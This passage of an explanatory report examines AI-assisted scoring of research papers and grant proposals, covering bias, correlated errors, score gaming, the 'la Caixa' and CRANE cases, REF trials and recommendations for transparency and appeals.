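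At another conference, AAAI-26, reviewers could read an AI review alongside the human ones. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), most said it hadn't changed their evaluation, but a minority said it had. People may not notice such an influence, so a better test would record each expert's score, show the AI score to a random half, and then let everyone revise. NeurIPS 2026 planned a related trial that randomly assigns reviewers to work without AI help, with open-ended AI help, or with structured AI help.

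### The same error at every institution

Suppose assessors wrongly mark down 10% of good applicants, and one good applicant applies to five universities. If the universities' errors are independent, the chance that all five mark the applicant down is 1 in 100,000. If all five use the same model and instructions, the chance is close to 10%. Each university's error rate is 10% in both cases, so no university could detect the problem by testing its own results.

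*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* makes this argument about peer review and extends it to gaming, since a rewriting strategy that raises one model's scores can raise other models' scores too. In its experiment, AI rewriting raised scores from all three evaluator models and made the papers' abstracts and introductions more alike. Their average similarity rose from 0.497 to 0.529, on a scale where 1 is identical in meaning.

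Using a different model at each university would help only partly, because the leading models share many errors. But human assessors aren't independent either. Committees see the same journal names and citation counts on an applicant's CV, so one misleading number can already harm someone at all five universities.

A single error can have lasting effects. Trattner and LaRosa describe a 2018 study of Dutch research funding that compared early-career applicants with nearly identical review scores on either side of the cut-off. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much further funding as the narrow losers, partly because the losers were less likely to apply again. If later funders had all used the same evaluator, they might also have repeated its mistake.

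### Thelwall's argument and the record of citation metrics

In a 2025 paper, Thelwall compares AI scores with *bibliometrics*, which are indicators based on publications and citations, and sees three advantages in AI scores. They correlate more strongly with expert scores in most fields. They cover more research, because citation counts take two or three years to become useful and are nearly worthless in the arts and humanities. They may also reflect rigour, originality and value to society, while citations directly reflect only influence on other scholars. He stresses that neither kind of indicator measures quality.

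The drawbacks he lists are unknown biases, low transparency, a lack of research on practical uses and potentially more serious gaming. His main systemic concern is that if models rely on the claims in abstracts, authors will game the scores by overselling their work. If average AI scores replace journal impact factors, which are based on how often a journal's articles are cited, editors will have a reason to let them. Abstracts would then become less useful to readers and perhaps to the models. He concludes that too much is unknown to use AI scores in any important context.

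Researchers have since tested many of the suspected biases, and Li and colleagues' experiment supports the first step of Thelwall's gaming argument. The later steps, in which editors relax their standards and abstracts lose their value, are still predictions. The table compares these predictions with the responses to citation metrics that he describes there and in *Large language models and responsible research evaluation* (Thelwall, 2026).

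| Who responds | Citation metrics | AI scores |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Excessive self-citation and groups that cite each other | Experiments show gains from bolder framing; some authors revise after AI feedback |
| Journals | Manipulation of impact factors | Prediction: looser limits on claims, or style rules designed for models |
| Researchers choosing topics | An incentive to enter highly cited specialities and prefer theory to applied work | Prediction: a move towards high-scoring topics |
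| Universities | An incentive to hire for citation rates or prizes to rise in league tables | Prediction: the same, if league tables adopt AI scores |

Thelwall considers citation gaming a minor concern in research evaluation so far, except in journal rankings. This may understate the problem. The title of a 2019 comparison of countries that he cites, by Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich, describes citation gaming as "induced by bibliometric evaluation". He also interprets the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, a campaign against overusing journal-based metrics, as a response to researchers who had come to overvalue particular journals. The impact factor could have that effect without fraud, just by influencing careers.

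### Why the effects might be milder than today's

AI scores could give authors better incentives than citations do. An institution can instruct a model to reward rigour or benefit to patients, which it can't do with citation counts. Authors writing for that model may then explain why their work is rigorous or how it benefits patients. Expert review also rewards persuasive writing, so some of the overselling expected under AI scoring already happens. Authors who want to publish in a good journal still have to get their claims past its editors and reviewers, which limits how much they can exaggerate to impress a model later.

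The measured gains from rewriting are also modest, and they shrink with repetition. If most authors soon get the same help, much of the advantage will disappear, and refitting can remove the general rise in scores that remains. This is less reassuring for authors who can't or won't use AI, and for those whose field expects cautious claims.

The state of human peer review strengthens the case. ICML's submissions rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, and its reviewers have limited time for each paper. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier conference experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw the researchers had inserted. Even where ICML banned language models, detection software classed only 52% of reviews as human-written, although such software often mistakes polished human text for AI text. The realistic alternative to an AI score may therefore be a hurried review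 that a model has influenced, with no record of which model or how.

Gaming an AI score, however, takes unusually little money or effort. To raise a citation count, an author has to publish more papers or persuade other people to cite the existing ones, and the citations are public, so investigators can examine them. In the experiment on 60 conference papers, an AI rewrite cost about $0.25 per paper and required nobody else's cooperation. Readers who saw only the published version would have no record of what the author had changed.

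## Deciding what the scores may be used for

Whether an evaluator is accurate enough depends on the consequences of a wrong score and on who can correct it. A score that is half a star too low hardly matters in a study of 10,000 papers, but it can lose an applicant a grant.

| Use | Cost of a wrong score | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Background research on many papers | A misleading finding, if the errors are systematic | Other researchers, if the data are open |
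| Checking a department's average | A needless second look, or false reassurance | Staff who read some of the papers |
| Extra opinion for reviewers | A reviewer moves towards the wrong score | The reviewer, who has read the work |
| Breaking ties | One of several similar proposals loses | Usually nobody |
| Flagging weak items for human review | A strong item gets only a quick, sceptical reading | The people who check flagged items |
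| Rejection without human review | A strong item is lost | The applicant, if there is an appeal |

A model's score, used as an extra opinion, does the least harm when it leads to more human reading. Sandström and Thelwall suggest comparing model scores with reviewers' scores to find proposals that happened to get several harsh or several generous reviewers. If the model is wrong about one of these proposals, somebody spends an hour on an unnecessary extra reading.

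They also suggest using model scores to break ties, which they think would be quicker than a committee's decision and at least as fair. This is harder to justify because tied proposals are close in quality, so an evaluator that correlates with experts at 0.33 across all proposals will do worse among the tied ones. The result would be close to a lottery, except that a real lottery has no bias against particular topics.

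### Proposals near the cut-off

Suppose a funder rejects every proposal whose converted score falls below a line. If a proposal's true score is *d* above the line, the evaluator's bias on its topic is *b*, and individual errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the chance of a wrongful rejection is

$$P = \Phi\left(-\frac{d+b}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. With σ = 0.6 and *d* = 0.3, the chance is Φ(−0.5), or about 31%. A bias of −0.2 changes this to Φ(−0.17), or about 43%.

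| True score above the line | Chance of rejection, no bias | Chance of rejection, bias of −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43% | 57% |
| 0.3 | 31% | 43% |
| 0.6 | 16% | 25% |
| 1.0 | 5% | 9% |

Random errors near the line do little harm, because they swap proposals that are nearly equal. But the bias adds about 12 rejections for every 100 proposals that are 0.3 above the line, and all 12 are on the same topic.

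These figures are optimistic when the line is high and the conversion is a regression, because regression pulls the scores of strong work towards the average. In the earlier regression example, a paper that experts would score 3.8 gets a converted score below 3.5 about 72% of the time. The funder would have to set a lower line for converted scores than for expert scores.

### Human checks at the "la Caixa" Foundation

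The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity, runs a health research programme that receives 500 to 700 applications a year and has recently funded 5% to 7% of them. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes how the foundation screens them. Three small language models, trained on earlier proposals and their review scores, each sort a new proposal into a bottom, middle or top class. If all three choose the bottom class, two experienced reviewers briefly check the proposal. Either reviewer can send it on to full peer review if they have a reasonable doubt about removing it.

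The foundation first ran this system in 2022 alongside its normal process, without acting on the results. The table compares that trial with two later rounds. The 2025 figures come from *When AI rejects your grant proposal*.

| Round | Applications | Flagged by the models | Rescued by reviewers | Removed before full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86, on paper only |
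| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 |

In the trial, one project that the models flagged and both reviewers agreed to discard later won funding through the normal process. If the foundation had discarded 86 proposals at random, it would have lost four or five winners, so the screening probably did better than chance. The reviewers also wanted to discard another eventual winner, which the models hadn't flagged but the foundation had mixed in with the flagged proposals. Both projects were very different from those the programme usually funds.

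In the two live rounds, reviewers kept more than a third of the proposals that the models had flagged. None of the 30 kept in the trial reached the final interviews. One of the 35 kept in 2023 did, but it wasn't funded. Nobody can tell how the proposals that reviewers removed would have fared, because they never had a full review. Removing them avoided a modest 11% to 13% of full reviews.

The human check protects proposals better when reviewers make up their own minds. For the proposal with a 43% chance of falling below the line, the chance of wrongful removal drops to about 4% if each of two reviewers has an independent 31% chance of also misjudging it. But if knowing that the models flagged it raises each reviewer's chance of agreeing to 60%, the chance of wrongful removal is about 16%. The foundation's reviewers raised this concern. The foundation decided to keep telling them which proposals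 the models had flagged, because otherwise they would have to do a full review, but to stress that wrongly removing a proposal is worse than reviewing one unnecessarily.

Carbonell Cortés and colleagues are mainly concerned that applicants can't contest a removal, and they conclude that the "la Caixa" Foundation must create a way to do so. *Innovative approaches to improve research assessment* (Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz, 2025) lists plans to explain the algorithm's results and give the public access to the algorithm. The foundation's 2026 rules for a related healthcare research call still allow no appeal against dismissal at the eligibility stage.

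### AI rejection at CRANE

CRANE is a cyber-security research network funded by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). In June 2026 it invited proposals for pilot projects worth up to about £580,000 in total. CRANE (2026) told applicants in the call document that it might use AI tools "in initial assessment", that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews, and that an award panel would make the final ranking decisions.

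On 25 September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had rejected half of the proposals before anyone read them. Its 5 October article, *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026), reported that CRANE had agreed, after criticism from academics, to review all the applications again. The first projects could already have been starting by then under the original timetable. In early December, CRANE's *Calls and Funding* page listed the call as closed and mentioned neither the AI triage nor the reassessment.

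The call's general promise of human judgement did not guarantee that a person would read every proposal, because a panel can make every final ranking decision without seeing half of them. Applicants could reasonably have expected a person to read theirs, particularly as one of the call's suggested research topics was how to avoid automation bias (people's tendency to defer to machines) and keep meaningful human control. The call document set out no appeal route.

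Rejecting half of the proposals is much riskier than flagging the weakest sixth, as "la Caixa" did in 2025. The table gives the share of the experts' top tenth that each approach would reject or flag, assuming that both sets of scores follow a bell curve. The first two correlations are the average and the best from Sandström and Thelwall's study of Swedish fellowship applications. The third is from the regression example.

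| Correlation with experts | Top-tenth proposals in the evaluator's bottom half | Top-tenth proposals in its bottom sixth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 35% | 9% |
| 0.33 | 27% | 5% |
| 0.68 | 6% | 0.3% |

At a correlation of 0.33, a funder that rejected the bottom half unread would lose more than a quarter of the proposals its experts would have liked best. The Swedish study may underestimate how well a model can do, because it used medium-sized models and proposals from 1994, and because random error in the panels' scores lowered the correlations. Even so, a funder that wants to reject half its applicants this way should first show that its own evaluator does much better.

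### Strong correlations on REF environment statements

An evaluator can agree with experts far more closely than this and still not be good enough to replace them. Departments in the REF submit a statement on their research environment, covering strategy, staff, income and facilities. The environment part of the assessment counted for 15% of the result in 2021. *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?*, published in December 2025, tested ChatGPT-4o mini on 1,872 of these statements. Most REF studies of articles use a proxy score, but this study could use the panels' published result for each environment submission.

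The rank correlation with the panels' scores was above 0.7 in 14 of the 34 fields and between 0.6 and 0.7 in another 13. Some of this agreement may reflect reputation, since the statements reveal which university wrote them. The model may also have seen publicity about the results in training. On 58 statements in communication and library studies, the newer ChatGPT 5 reached 0.82, compared with 0.67 for ChatGPT-4o mini.

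The study still concludes that people are unlikely to consider such correlations high enough to delegate the assessment fully. If scores follow a bell curve and the correlation is 0.7, about a quarter of department pairs will be in the opposite order from the experts' ranking, which is a lot when the order affects public funding.

The model's scores were also far too high. They averaged above 3.65 in every field, even though the model was prompted to be very strict. In Clinical Medicine, it gave 23 of 31 departments the maximum of 4*, while the panel gave 4* to only four. No monotone conversion can separate those 23 departments, because they all have the same raw score. ChatGPT 5.1 did no better in that field, where its correlation of 0.31 was not statistically significant.

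One likely reason is that panels compare departments within a field, while the model scored each statement alone, so its scores may not reflect what is normal for the field. ChatGPT 5's explanations of why 29 communication and library departments fell short of 4* all cited research income, and it wasn't clear that they allowed for differences in funding between disciplines.

The study recommends using the scores to cross-check panels and to give departments informal feedback on drafts. It suggests the scores might have a larger role where no experts are available. The first two uses fit the evidence because somebody who knows the field can ignore a bad score.

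### What funders and assessors are doing now

UKRI announced eight changes to grant assessment in September 2026, as part of a plan to cut processing times by at least half by 2031. One is to explore AI-assisted assessment, starting with a trial that compares AI's conclusions about past applications with the decisions people made. UKRI promises to keep expert human judgement "at the heart of every decision". It is also testing triage in which its own staff could reject applications before peer review.

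A retrospective trial can't harm any applicant, so it is a sensible place to start. But each past decision is only one panel's opinion. If the AI disagrees with the panel, the trial can't show which was right unless UKRI asks a second panel. It also can't show how applicants would write if they knew AI was scoring their proposals.

UKRI is paying for other tests. Open University's *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant* describes a 12-month project that tries AI in four roles, using both funded and unfunded applications. AI will filter out weak proposals, act as a third reviewer, combine other reviewers' opinions, and score single criteria such as originality. Testing each role separately is useful because an evaluator might be a good third reviewer but a bad filter.

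The UK Metascience Unit is a government-backed team that studies how research works. Research Agenda's *The metascience unit sets out its thinking on AI-powered research evaluation* (2026) reports that its co-head, Ben Steyn, wants a "basket" of indicators for qualities such as novelty, rigour and impact, each validated for its own task. Steyn argues that giving a paper to a language model without detailed instructions risks "abdicating responsibility and accountability". He says that the unit's job is to build evidence, and that it has not committed to using the indicators.

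Separate indicators would be easier to calibrate, because each could have its own anchor set and its errors would be easier to trace. Somebody would still have to decide how much weight to give rigour relative to novelty, and the unit is funding a project, involving philosophers, to examine who that should be.

Research England, which helps run the REF, is more cautious. Its interim head of research environment, Catriona Firth, says in Times Higher Education's *REF ‘not the place’ to experiment with AI assessment* (2026) that too much money is at stake to experiment in the REF. She was discussing the round after 2029, and said Research England would not adopt anything "completely radical and different" before testing it. The rules for 2029 already leave judgements of quality to people.

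Outside the UK, Stanford Impact Labs, which funds research at Stanford University, has tried using AI for an extra opinion late in its funding cycle. Its *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* explains that staff ran the cycle as usual, then showed AI reports to key decision makers before they finished the shortlist. The reports often agreed with the staff's assessments, and they included points about marginal proposals that human reviewers had missed. This order lets a funder see what the AI added, but the account doesn't establish that the final choices were better.

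Carbonell Cortés and colleagues note that by 2024 two other funders, the US National Institutes of Health and the Australian Research Council, had banned the use of generative AI to analyse proposals and write reviews because of concerns about accuracy, confidentiality and bias.

### The case for wider use

Supporters of wider use argue that human review can't keep up. Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data* reports that applications to UKRI rose by more than 80% in seven years while the number of grants halved, which implies that an application's chance of success fell by more than 70%. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) describes a study of 12 funders around the world, which found that applications were 57% higher on average in 2025 than in 2022.

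Reviewers are also hard to find. Sandström and Thelwall were told that nine out of ten people UKRI asks for a review say no. Slow decisions can make urgent research less valuable, and a tired or unqualified reviewer may do no better than a model. Supporters can also point to the cost of the present system. *AI could transform research assessment* puts the cost of REF 2021 at £471 million, an average of £3 million for each of the 157 participating institutions.

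These are good reasons to try AI, but not enough to justify letting it make decisions. The REF's cost, spread over the eight years between rounds, is about 3% of the £2 billion a year that its results help to distribute. The "la Caixa" health programme also spends about 3% of its funding on selection. If a cheaper method sent even a few per cent of the money to weaker research, the loss could outweigh the saving.

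There are also ways to reduce the load without AI. Salmon (2026), in *The challenges of grant assessment reform*, attributes the pressure partly to tighter finances, which no evaluator can relieve, and discusses alternatives such as limiting how many applications each university can submit. Universities then have to choose among their researchers, and may do it badly.

### The case against any use

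Some critics would reject even a well-calibrated evaluator, partly because they think applicants deserve a judgement about the proposal itself. The models in Sandström and Thelwall's study scored proposals about as well from the title and summary as from the full text, as also happens with journal articles. Such scores can be right on average and still give a rejected applicant no reason related to their methods.

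Another objection is that evaluators favour the kind of work that was funded in the past. In Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded*, the researcher Geraint Rees warns that if AI agents write proposals and other agents review them, funders will measure "how well agents simulate what funders have previously rewarded". The "la Caixa" process would have discarded the unusual project that went on to win funding. This is a small example of the danger, although two human reviewers misjudged the project too.

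A more accurate evaluator also wouldn't help the neglected topics that Trattner and LaRosa describe, because it would agree more closely with panels that already favour projects with data in hand. They argue that funders need a way to support worthwhile questions that can't yet compete.

These objections are strongest against letting a model reject proposals. They are much weaker against background research, where no applicant's chances depend on a single score, or against a cross-check that only prompts another human reading. The evidence so far supports both uses if the user tests for bias. It also supports cautious trials of flagging, as long as people read every flagged item and experts fully review a random sample of those removed. None of the studies or trials described here supports rejecting grant proposals that nobody has read.

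### What to publish before using the scores

Before applications close, an assessor whose scores will affect people should publish enough information for outsiders to check those scores. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues recommend publishing the details, including which stages are automated, along with the rules of the call. CRANE stated that it "may use AI tools", which gave applicants almost no information about what would happen to their proposals.

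For the anchor set, the assessor should state how many items experts scored, how it chose them, who the experts were, whether they could see the AI scores, and how well they agreed. The proposals themselves can stay confidential.

Applicants need to know the model version, the conversion rule and the cut-off. An assessor that withholds the full prompt to prevent gaming should at least let an independent auditor read it.

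For each large field, method and type of applicant, the assessor should report the average bias with its margin of error, and the share of proposals that experts would pass but the evaluator would reject. If a group is too small to test, the assessor should say so and have people review its proposals in full.

The assessor should commit in advance to fully reviewing a random sample of rejected proposals, and state what result would make it stop using the scores. One year's sample may be too small to rule out many mistakes. If "la Caixa" fully reviewed 20 of the 76 proposals it removed in 2025 and found none worth funding, up to nine of the 76 could still have been worth funding, at 95% confidence. If it did this for five years and found none among 100 of 380 removed proposals, the limit would be about nine of the 380.

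A rejected applicant should receive the score, the cut-off and a reason, and be able to ask for a review by somebody who hasn't seen the AI's score. The applicant shouldn't have to prove that the model was wrong, because only the assessor has the data to show that. Appeals also have to finish before the money runs out, so the assessor should delay the awards or hold back some funding. In its call document, CRANE promises to keep records of its decision-making until March 2030. Those records would help an investigator, but too late for an applicant whose project was due to start in October.
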